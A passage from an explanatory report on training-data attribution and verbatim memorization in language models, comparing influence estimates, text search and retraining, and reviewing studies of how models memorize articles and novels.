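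| TRAK, TrackStar | Shrink every gradient to a shorter list with random projections, then estimate H from the short lists |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Estimate H one layer at a time, as a product of two much smaller tables |

Many of these methods estimate H from the gradients themselves. In *LoRIF* (2026), Li, Le and colleagues give the common form as

H ≈ GᵀG + λI

where G has one row for each training document's gradient and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The more documents push the parameters in a given direction, the more the formula discounts that direction.

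### Do the documents with the text rank highest?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to language models of this kind with at least 810 million parameters. It used EK-FAC to estimate influence and checked the estimates against a related quantity that requires adjusting the finished model. It did not check them by retraining, so it could not establish that leaving out the top-ranked documents would change the output.

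A year later, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole training corpus of 160 billion tokens. In a separate test, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that stated each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For comparison, they used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

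BM25, which does not use the model, was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that influenced the model's answer. To measure this influence, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recorded how much more probable the correct answer became. Many influential texts did not contain the fact and only gave the model more training on a name or a type of answer. This test measures a sentence's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training.

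Chang and colleagues also found that earlier tests had been too easy. An existing method, TRAK, scored 0.401 when it had to pick the right sentence from a few hundred, on a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always came first. When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. They attribute much of the drop to how TRAK computes and scales its gradients.

Attribution methods have mostly done worse in later tests than their mathematics would suggest. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and simple alternatives that do not estimate influence sometimes did as well or better.

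In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) tested how far text matching and influence agree. They wrote 100 prompts with the help of Google's Gemini, had OLMo2-1B answer them, and ranked 100,000 training documents for each answer, once by text matching (BM25) and once by estimated influence (EK-FAC). On average, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents. Unrelated rankings would share 0.1 on average, so the two methods agree more than chance would produce. For plain gradient similarity, the overlap was 1 percent.

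No one retrained a model without the top documents, so the study does not show which list was right. The documents were also sampled from a corpus of trillions of tokens, so the sample would seldom include a page containing a given passage.

Sindlinger and colleagues returned to retraining as their ground truth. They removed all sentences that supported a fact or a grammatical pattern, trained a GPT-2-type model on the rest, and kept only the cases that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. An accurate attribution method should rank the removed sentences highest. To make the test more precise, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version, such as "Paris is in Germany", from its influence on the right one.

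For one grammatical pattern, the choice of words after "there are", up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For facts, the highest figures were 35 percent with one corpus and 26 percent with Wikipedia. Under K-FAC, 66 percent of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These ranked higher because the method scales every gradient to the same length, and a single name makes up most of a very short text.

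Some of these sentences may be real causes, since a model that has read "Paris" thousands of times is more likely to answer "Paris". The models were small, however, with at most 5.6 billion training tokens, and the researchers trained each one only once. None of these recent tests traces a long verbatim passage, whose sources should be easier to find because a passage has far more distinctive words than a fact.

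An investigator could use this subtraction in the invented case by computing each page's influence on the passage with A's word at token 72, then subtracting its influence on the same passage with the forum's word. The influence of the text that Article A and the posts share would cancel, and the score would show which pages made the model more likely to choose the word it wrote over the other one.

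### How copies distort the ranking

How redundancy affects these estimates depends on how they treat H. Suppose k copies of a page have the same gradient, of length 1, and no other document pushes the model in that direction. Plain gradient similarity gives each copy a score of 1 for its own text, so sixty copies have a combined score of 60, although the last fifty-nine taught the model much less than the first. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this over-counting of near-duplicates as a weakness of methods that add up individual scores.

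With H ≈ GᵀG + λI, each of k copies scores 1 / (k + λ). If λ is 1, a single copy scores 0.5, while each of sixty copies scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The sixty scores add up to 0.98, which is a much more reasonable estimate for the group, but each copy looks unimportant on its own. A unique page with a modest connection to the passage could outrank all sixty. Methods such as TrackStar, which rescale every gradient to length 1 after applying H, give each copy the full score again. Grouping copies before ranking helps in every case.

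In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how much attribution worsens when several documents state the same fact. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so that only their own documents could be the source. They then varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each fact and measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that an attribution method ranked in its top N.

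| | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 0.9 | below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Most other gradient methods did badly even with one document. When the researchers added documents that looked like the question but described an irrelevant function, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that a word search could find.

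Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and the score for the whole document buries them among the rest. A forum thread that contains one quotation from Article A would have the same problem. The usual training error adds to it because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident:

gradient of the usual error = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds error

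The log-odds error is −log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. At p = 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds error. This small gradient is a serious drawback for tracing memorized text, where most tokens have probabilities close to 1.

In a case with fifty documents per fact and added distractors, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Yu and colleagues also tested the changes on an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much worse it did on the facts. The changes increased the drop from 30 to 46 percent with EK-FAC and from 8 to 40 percent with TRAK. The tests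 covered only one-token answers, so for now they support tracing a single disputed word better than a whole passage.

### What each method can prove, and at what cost

| Method | What a positive result establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | The corpus contains a page with this wording | Seconds per query, once the index exists |
| Influence estimate | The finished model's parameters suggest that this page affected the output | Hours on many processors, or a very large index |
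| Retraining without a group of pages | With this corpus and training method, the output depended on the group | Several complete training runs for each version |

A text search such as OLMoTrace can show that Article A was in the training data, and an influence estimate can suggest that it contributed to the model's output. Only retraining can show that the model would not have produced the passage without the article. Researchers can also alter a finished model's internal activations, but that tests how the model produces the passage, not which documents it learned the passage from.

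Estimating influence across a real corpus takes a lot of computation. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to rank 100,000 documents for one prompt. They calculate that ranking a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 newer processors. TrackStar avoids repeating the work by storing 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million stretches of text, which takes about 96 terabytes at four bytes per number. A suffix array for the same text, 160 billion tokens at seven bytes each, would take about 1.1 terabytes.

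Li and colleagues cut the storage by a factor of up to 20 by splitting each compressed gradient into two short lists. Their largest test used a model with 70 billion parameters but covered only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, not the much larger corpus used to pretrain it.

Text search can narrow the set of documents before the step that takes the most compute. When Anders and colleagues used EK-FAC to tell BM25's top 100 documents from 100 random ones, the AUC was 0.83. When they used BM25 to tell EK-FAC's top documents from random ones, it was only 0.63, so a BM25 search would miss many documents that EK-FAC ranks as influential. This is less of a worry for a verbatim passage, since Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording contributes much more to memorization than shared meaning. An investigator can search for every page with a piece of the passage, sort the copies into groups,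 estimate each group's influence and use retraining to test only the few that seem to matter.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could select the method whose ranking supports a desired claim and leave out the others. In a lawsuit, the publisher might present a method that ranks the article first, and the developer one that ranks the forum posts first. Choosing the method, the score and the grouping of copies before seeing any rankings would prevent this, as would testing the method on planted passages whose source is known.

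For a closed model, only the developer has the corpus, the saved versions and the training program that these tests require. Training a smaller model on the same corpus would be much cheaper, but it would give weak evidence about Article A, because smaller models memorize less and could fail to learn a page that occurs once even if the large model learned it. A better compromise is to resume training from a version saved before the article appeared in training, once with the article and once without it. This isolates what the article added to what the model had already learned from the fragments. It cannot test the effect of the fragments if most of them appeared before that version was saved.

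## Looking for the difference inside the model

An investigator who has only the finished model cannot retrain it with a document left out, but could examine its internal computations as it produces the passage. Text learned from one whole copy might leave different traces there than text assembled from fragments.

A model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward blocks transform the result. The parameters that control these steps, also called weights, stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular text are its activations. Researchers have found signs of memorization in both weights and activations, but they have mostly sorted memorized text by how often it occurs in the corpus, not by which documents the model learned it from.

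### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

Much of this work builds on the categories of Prashanth and colleagues. They took a published list of 64-token sequences from the training data of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For every sequence on the list, a model given the first 32 tokens produces the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding. They sorted the sequences with simple rules:

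| Category | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | More than five exact copies of the 32-token continuation in the corpus | Web boilerplate, liturgy, software licenses |
| Reconstruction | The text repeats a pattern or counts upward | Chapter indexes, numbered code |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Legal and religious passages |

They set the threshold at five copies because perplexity separated memorized from unmemorized sequences most clearly at six copies. Perplexity hardly separated them for text with very many copies.

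Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 percent of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest, while reconstruction barely increased. Prashanth and colleagues conclude that larger models memorize more rare text.

Their "reconstruction" means template completion, and none of the three categories covers reconstruction from fragments. In the invented case, the sequence from token 37 to token 100 has tokens 69 to 100 as its continuation. That continuation occurs exactly once, in Article A, so their rules class it as recollection. Sixty forum posts contain the same 32 tokens with one word changed, but the count excludes them.

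The same thing may have happened with real text. Legal and religious passages exist in many slightly different versions, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models learned the small differences between them. Part of the rise to 11.34 percent could therefore come from larger models making better use of near-duplicates. In one of their checks, however, rare sequences were no more likely to be memorized if the corpus held many others with a similar meaning and a similarly worded first half. But that check didn't compare the wording of the second half, which the model has to produce.

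### What happens while a model recites

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, the paper behind the Stanford experiments described earlier, examined the rarest sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorized. These made up about 6 percent of the memorized sequences in their sample, and all of them fell into four groups:

| Type | Share | Description |
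|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose variable parts are usually in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Versions of a common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | Number sequences and repetitions |
| Composition | 8% | Common patterns that the prompt shows how to combine |

The variations are near-duplicates that exact search had missed. The compositions most resemble text built from pieces, although the prompt supplies the plan for joining the pieces.

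To study how recitation works, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same data, starting from the same saved version of Pythia. In each pair, the treatment model also received new texts at regular intervals, and the control model did not. This is a small-scale version of the compromise proposed earlier for closed models.

They then gave the treatment model the opening of a memorized text, replaced its activations for one token at one layer with activations from a random text, and checked whether the model's next word changed. Many later tokens did not depend on the opening, although all of them should have if it had activated a stored copy of the whole passage. These tokens depended on nearby words instead, as a closing parenthesis depends on the one that opened it, and fewer tokens depended on the opening later in the passage. Huang and colleagues infer that the model memorizes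 some tokens and fills in the others with its general knowledge of language.

A second experiment copied activations from a treatment model into its control, both with 160 million parameters, and tested about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized sequences. The control model already predicted a quarter of these tokens correctly. For the rest, copying the last layer's activations usually made it produce the next memorized token, but no copied activations made it continue the memorized text for four tokens. In most layers, more than half of the successful interventions still worked when that layer's attention or feed-forward block used the control model's weights. The two models therefore did much of the computation in the same way, although only one was trained on the text.

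Huang and colleagues call this process reconstruction, but it does not involve fragments. They trained the treatment model on whole copies of texts published after the corpus was collected, having checked that none overlapped with the corpus by 50 characters or more. The model had therefore certainly learned the texts directly, yet it still filled in parts of them from general language ability. Seeing a model fill gaps therefore does not show that it learned the passage in pieces.

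Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the smallest sets of components that start a memorized text or keep it going. The components that start a text can also continue it, but some others can only continue it. If a model reconstructs a passage from separate pieces, it might need the starting components again where one piece ends and the next begins. Activity in those components around token 61 of the invented passage would therefore suggest reconstruction. This is an extrapolation from their result, and no published study appears to have tested it.

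### Reading attention patterns

For a 64-token sequence, each attention head produces a 64 by 64 table of numbers showing how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image classifiers on these tables. They reasoned that if a category of memorized text matches a real difference in how the model works, a classifier should learn to recognize it quickly. They tested 54 ways of sorting the text into categories on three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters.

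They scored each sorting by the lowest F1 score among its categories. F1 combines the share of a category's members that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct.

| Categories | Lowest F1 score |
|---|---|
| Not memorized, recite, reconstruct, recollect | 64.7% |
| Not memorized, at most 50 copies, code, other memorized text | 72.8% |
| Not memorized, reconstruct, other memorized text | 87.7% |
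| Not memorized, guess, recall | 89.0% |

In the best sorting, "guess" covers memorized sequences in which the prompt largely determines the continuation, judged by how much the wording of the two overlaps. "Recall" covers all other memorized text. Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but after Dentan and colleagues adjusted for chance, the three-way version still scored higher, at 83.6 percent compared with 63.7 percent.

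Guessed text showed diagonal lines in the lower layers, where tokens in the continuation drew on matching tokens in the prompt. Recalled text relied more on the upper layers, where each token drew mainly on the few before it. Sequences with few copies had no distinct pattern, and the classifiers often confused them with the other kinds. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization from a few exposures is partly an illusion.

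The score of 89 percent is easy to overrate. A program could identify "Guess" cases by comparing the prompt with the continuation, without looking inside a model. The classifier confirms that repeated wording shows up in attention, which helps an investigator recognize copying from the prompt. But the "Recall" category includes both a passage learned from one complete article and a passage learned from sixty altered quotations.

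Even a classifier that predicted the older categories perfectly would not have identified the source of a memorized passage. The categories are based on counts of exact copies, so the classifier would have learned to recognize duplication. Copies of a frequently duplicated passage may come from whole articles or from quotations, and a passage with few exact copies may have hundreds of near-duplicates.

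Dentan and colleagues studied models from only one family, so their results may not transfer to others. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* tested 20 models from six families by disabling one attention head at a time and measuring how much of each memorized sequence the model still produced. The heads that mattered most were in similar layers within a family but in different layers across families. An investigator would have to retrain a classifier built on Pythia before using it on OLMo.

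### Signs in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorization in a model's weights. They applied K-FAC, an approximation also used to estimate a document's influence, to measure how sharply the model's average error changes when its weights move in different directions. Because a change that matters only for one memorized passage hardly affects the average, directions used for recitation should look flat, while directions used for all kinds of text should look sharply curved.

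OLMo-2 7B showed this pattern. In one of its upper layers, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to the other text. Removing the flat directions suppressed recitation, even of passages the researchers had not used to choose which directions to remove. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, so these directions support other abilities as well as recitation.

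This method can help separate recitation from ordinary writing, but Merullo and colleagues did not vary where the memorized text came from. A model might use the flat directions to recite both an article it learned whole and one it learned from altered copies.

### How training strengthens and weakens a passage

Pythia's developers saved many versions of each model during training, so researchers can also watch a memory form. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of each training update on a passage into three factors:

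change in error = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the model's error on the passage responds to changes in the weights. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the update moves the weights in a direction that lowers that error. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensitivity is 2, the update has size 0.1, and the alignment is 0.3. The error then falls by 0.06, the product of the three. If later updates of the same size on other text each have an alignment of −0.05, each raises the error by 0.01, and six of them cancel the reduction.

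Eichin and colleagues compared 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected ones and two groups of 32 that Pythia 1B had not memorized. Memorized sequences benefited more from updates on their own text, with an average alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the unmemorized ones. Updates on other training text worked against the recited sequences from early in training but had almost no average effect on the recollected ones. They conclude that text with many copies needs them because other training keeps overwriting it, while rare text survives because other training leaves the relevant weights alone.

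A simple classifier used these measurements and the model's error on each sequence to predict which sequences the final model would reproduce. At step 10,000, early in training, it was right 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent when it used only the error. With a tiny fraction of a percent of its weights set to zero, the model reproduced almost none of the memorized sequences, and its predictions for other text were only slightly worse. The measurements therefore do locate weights that the model needs to recite memorized text.

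These results are weaker evidence that a model can memorize rare text without support from other text. The label "recollected" again means at most five exact copies. The researchers measured the effect of other text using a sample batch of about two million tokens at each saved version of the model. A sample that small would seldom include a near-duplicate of any particular sequence, so a legal clause that the model learned from many slightly different contracts would look as isolated as a unique one. The researchers also simulated the updates, because the Pythia release lacks some of the information needed to repeat the original ones. Finally, when they ran the model on their own computers, 10 to 20 percent of the sequences drawn from the published list of memorized text did not match exactly, probably because of tiny numerical differences, so an exact match over 32 tokens is a fragile test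 of memorization.

### Passages seen only once

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) report that a model can fail to reproduce a sequence and then recover it later without seeing it again. They followed sequences that Pythia 1B had seen once, early in training, and kept only those that a compression program could not shorten much. They gave each saved version of the model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn the 64 tokens it generated next into the true text.

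The edit counts rose and fell without any trend. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. The researchers call these latent memories. They could also recover these sequences at step 10,000 by adding a little random noise to every weight, repeating this 200 times and keeping the best result. The noise did not recover sequences the model had trained on but never memorized, or sequences it had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 outputs from the unchanged model did not reliably recover the latent memories.

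For tracing a passage, the weak point is the claim that the model saw a text only once. Duan and colleagues counted two texts as repeats only if they shared a run of at least 30 tokens, so a copy with a changed word every 25 tokens would count as unrelated. Both examples they print are stock text. One is an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel that sends Spanish speakers elsewhere, and the other is a blog's advice to check product claims with the manufacturer. A later version of the model produced a different wording of the Ubuntu message, which suggests that it had learned several wordings. The effect of the noise is real, but the noise may have uncovered text learned from a mixture of near-duplicates, a case of mosaic memory.

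To test whether a model can memorize a text from a single exposure, Huang and colleagues put a new text into one batch, continued training for 200 steps and measured the longest stretch the model reproduced. Pythia 6.9B reproduced at most about 12 tokens when the batch held 128 sequences, compared with 1,024 in Pythia's original batches. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite a newer set of open models, Hubble, as further support for the view that memorization takes substantial repetition. Duan and colleagues searched a large corpus for the sequences that a model did reproduce, so rare exceptions are still possible. To confirm an exception, researchers would need to rule out altered copies of the text as well as exact ones.

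### An experiment that would test provenance

All these studies look for patterns in memorized text whose history in the training data is only partly known. To find out whether a whole copy and a set of fragments leave different traces, researchers have to control which of the two the model is trained on.

The nearest published experiment does this but measures only the model's output probabilities. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning 128 versions of Pythia 2.8B on news stories. The training data varied in whether it contained a particular story and, separately, whether it contained near-duplicates of that story from other sites. This is the two-by-two design described earlier, applied to membership scores instead of reproduced passages.

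A standard membership test was calibrated to give false alarms 1 percent of the time on models that had seen neither the story nor its near-duplicates. When a model had trained only on the near-duplicates, the test wrongly identified the story as training data in 99.7 percent of cases. For stories without near-duplicates, the false alarm rate stayed at about 1 percent. Deleting the closest copies before training did not solve the problem. Replacing the near-duplicates with paraphrases reduced false alarms to 10 percent, at a looser setting calibrated for 5 percent.

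Training on the exact story still had a measurable effect. Among models that had trained on the near-duplicates, those that had also trained on the story itself gave it a higher score than those that had not 75 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. That difference is too weak to settle a single case, and in practice an auditor would have to know which near-duplicates the model had seen. The paper recommends that auditors who cannot rule out near-duplicates decline to say whether a model trained on the exact document.

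Activations might carry more information than output probabilities. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations to tell texts in the training data from others. The AUC reached 0.78 on one set of Wikipedia passages, well above that of a classifier that saw only the text, but it peaked at about 0.55 and 0.61 on two sets of chat data. They also measured separately how much a classifier could read from the activations and how much the model's own output step used, and found that fine-tuning on a text changed both. These tests concern membership, and it is still unknown whether activations can distinguish a whole copy from near-duplicates.

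A direct test could build on *Hubble* (2025) by inserting fragments as well as whole texts into the training data. *Hubble*'s main experiment trained eight models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted texts. Six more models received the inserted texts only during a particular half or quarter of training.

Suppose they write 1,000 new passages of 100 tokens and train four models. In each model, 250 passages appear as whole copies, 250 as copies that each contain errors, 250 as overlapping excerpts on different pages, and 250 do not appear at all. The groups then rotate:

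| Passages | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | Whole | Altered | Excerpts | Absent |
| 251–500 | Altered | Excerpts | Absent | Whole |
| 501–750 | Excerpts | Absent | Whole | Altered |
| 751–1,000 | Absent | Whole | Altered | Excerpts |

Each passage has each history in one of the four models, so its wording gives no clue to its history. The researchers would train a classifier to predict history from activations for some passages in three models, then test it on other passages in the fourth.

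The model must also predict the passages in each group about equally well. Otherwise the classifier could separate whole copies from fragments just by the model's confidence. By Shilov and colleagues' measure, matching 20 whole copies would take about 31 copies with 10 tokens replaced in each. That number would need adjusting through trial runs, because the training data would include no exact copy alongside the altered ones. Excerpts may need many more repetitions. If the models never reproduce the passages they were trained on only as excerpts, that would be evidence against this kind of reconstruction, at least for models of that size.

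The classifier's results would mean little without two comparisons. A classifier given only the text should do no better than chance. A classifier given only the output probabilities shows how much an investigator could learn without looking inside the model, and activations are useful only if a classifier that uses them does better. The researchers should also repeat the test on a second model family, because the important attention heads vary so much.

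The most important places to examine are those where the copies differ. For the invented passage, an investigator could disturb the activations for tokens 1 to 44, which are missing from the forum posts, and see whether the model still produces tokens 61 to 100. A model that learned the ending only from the posts should be largely unaffected, while one that learned it from Article A might change its output. But Huang and colleagues found that many tokens in directly memorized text also don't depend on the distant opening, so an unaffected output would be weak evidence that the model learned the ending from the posts, unless the trained models showed a clear difference between the groups. If no classifier could tell the groups apart, the methods might be too weak, or both histories might leave the model in nearly the same state.

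## Books: a whole copy or many quotations

Suppose a chatbot recites a page of a famous novel. The developer may have trained the model on the whole book, perhaps from a pirate collection such as Books3, or only on reviews, fan sites and study guides that together quote a good part of it. This is the same problem as with Article A and the forum posts, but a novel is about a thousand times as long as the invented passage, so an investigator can examine which parts of it the model can reproduce.

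### Recall follows popularity

Early evidence seemed to point to the web as the source. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 571 works of fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, hid the single character name in each passage and asked the model to supply it. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got no names right. GPT-4 was right 98 percent of the time for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent for the first Harry Potter book, but under 3 percent on average for novels nominated for the Pulitzer Prize.

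They then picked ten random passages from each book, took ten consecutive words from each passage, and counted exact matches on Google, on Bing and in two public training corpora. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of matches was between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the source. For later books, most still in copyright, it was between 0.21 and 0.41. Many of the matches for copyrighted books came from sites that carry excerpts, such as Goodreads, where readers post quotations, and the study sites Course Hero and LitCharts. But the site with the most matches was the Internet Archive, which hosts complete texts.

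Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both its web copies and the model's recall of it, so they do not conclude that the copies caused the recall. A widely read book like *Moby Dick* has more complete copies online, more copies in training collections and more quotations in reviews and journals, so a correlation between recall and any one of these cannot show which was the source. Other researchers use popularity as a stand-in for duplication. *Memorization* (2025), for example, grouped 32 Project Gutenberg books by their number of Goodreads ratings.

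A model can also learn a book's characters without memorizing its text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* describes giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data. The model named the hero, James Stark, who was not named in the prompt, but then generated a different story. Prompts of other lengths did no better at eliciting the book's text. A test based only on names might have counted this book as memorized.

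### Measuring how much of a book a model learned

In 2026, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the wording of four books Llama 3.1 70B had learned. Their software slides a 100-token window along the whole book in small steps. At each position, it computes the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, produces the next 50. The calculation allows only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so a continuation that contains any other token scores zero. Coverage is the share of the book that lies in at least one high-scoring continuation:

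coverage(τ) = characters in continuations that score above τ / all characters in the book

Overlapping text counts once. Two continuations of 200 characters that share 150 add 250 characters to the total, not 400.

The result depends on the threshold τ. The researchers set it by taking the highest score of any continuation in a control book and rounding it up to the next power of ten. The control was by the same author and came out after Llama 3.1's training data ended. If its highest score were 3 × 10⁻²², τ would be 10⁻²¹. Unlike the conformal test, this method has no stated error rate. It guarantees only that nothing in the control book scored above the threshold.

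Quotations in the later book can spoil this comparison. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games* itself. One line the model has memorized could push the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorization in the older book. The researchers therefore used Claude to search the web for the sources of the highest-scoring passages, checked each one by hand, and removed only text they had traced to an earlier source. They removed nothing from the older books, so any poem quoted in an older book would count toward that book's coverage.

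| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

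The thresholds are less extreme than they look. A score of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token. The model never sustained that average over 50 tokens of Dan Brown's new novel. In *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, only one continuation in the whole book passed.

Coverage can include text that the model would almost never recite. A continuation at the *Da Vinci Code* threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear with 95 percent probability, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per continuation, the model could reproduce 12.3 percent of the book exactly, or 18.7 percent if each continuation may contain up to five token edits. It had learned something specific about the wording of much of the rest, but not enough to recite it.

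Training on a complete copy of a book is clearly not enough for a model to memorize it. All four books were in Books3, which Meta used to train the model, so the training data included at least one complete copy of each. Yet the model showed almost no measurable memorization of *Killer Instinct*. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* adds that two earlier Meta models also trained on Books3, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, memorized less of highly memorized books such as *Harry Potter* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

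In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues found that models memorized the most popular books best and the majority of books hardly at all. Much of the memorized text was copyright notices, publishers' addresses, author biographies and lists of page numbers left over from file conversion. Many books contain nearly the same notices, so a model could learn one book's notice from other books. Coverage of 1 or 2 percent may therefore not come from the book's own text at all.

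As with the conformal test, a score above the threshold rules out a lucky guess but not learning from quotations. A passage from *The Hunger Games* will pass whether the model learned it from the novel or from a fan page.

### Scattered lines and long runs

The location of the memorized text gives an investigator information that coverage alone does not. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens. A model might know 200 separate passages of 100 tokens each, or it might know the first 20,000 tokens without a break. Coverage is 20 percent in both cases. Cooper and colleagues also drew a map of *The Hunger Games* that colors each character of the text by the highest score of any continuation containing it. On a map like this, a novel learned from quotations should appear as isolated marks at its famous lines. A novel learned from a whole copy can have long bands that also cover passages readers seldom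 quote, such as someone crossing a room or closing a door.

A low threshold, however, can hide the gaps between quotations on the map. Suppose the model gives each token in a memorized quotation a probability of 0.95 and each token of the unquoted text after it a probability of 0.1. A 50-token continuation whose last 20 tokens fall after the quotation then scores 0.95³⁰ × 0.1²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is still above the *Da Vinci Code* threshold. Two quotations 20 tokens apart would therefore look like one unbroken run. The effect is often smaller in practice, because a single token outside the model's 40 most likely makes the score zero. An investigator should still redraw the map with a much higher threshold and check whether the long bands remain.

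The two patterns can look very different in results from commercial models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), the paper whose five-word matches Cooper criticizes, also reports match lengths. In its largest experiment, 76.6 percent of the matched words were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6 percent were in matches of 50 words or more. But GPT-4o's long matches alone covered 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

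Could quotations add up to a whole novel? If N quotations of 60 tokens each fall at random places in a 100,000-token novel, the expected number of breaks, where one stretch of quoted text ends before the next begins, is roughly

breaks ≈ N × e^(−60N/100,000)

On average, 10,000 quotations cover each token six times but still leave about 25 gaps. It takes about 16,000 to reduce that to one. Real quotations cluster on favorite lines, so they would leave many more gaps. Neighboring quotations would also have to overlap enough for the model to get from one to the next, and small models were bad at this in the stitching experiments.

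For a few books, though, the web may have enough text. Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten random strings from the first Harry Potter book and got an average of 3,074 results per string, compared with 92 for *The Hunger Games*. Some of those pages quote a few lines and others contain the entire book, and the counts do not distinguish between them.

A long unbroken run is therefore good evidence that the training data contained long continuous stretches of the text, but it does not show that those stretches came from the book. *We Were Eight Years in Power* includes "The Case for Reparations", the Coates essay that Llama 3.1 70B can largely recite. Part of the book's 31.3 percent could come from *The Atlantic*'s website or from sites that reposted the essay.

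A long run also does not show how many whole copies the model trained on. The *Killer Instinct* example suggests that one copy in a corpus of this size usually leaves little trace, so a model that can recite a book probably trained on it many times. The training data may have included many copies from different websites, or the developer may have used one file repeatedly or given it extra weight. Distinctive wording can reveal a second source, as the old line about Sirius's bike did for *Harry Potter*, but it cannot show how many copies there were. Counting them would require the training data, which Meta has not released.

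### Searching the web for recited passages

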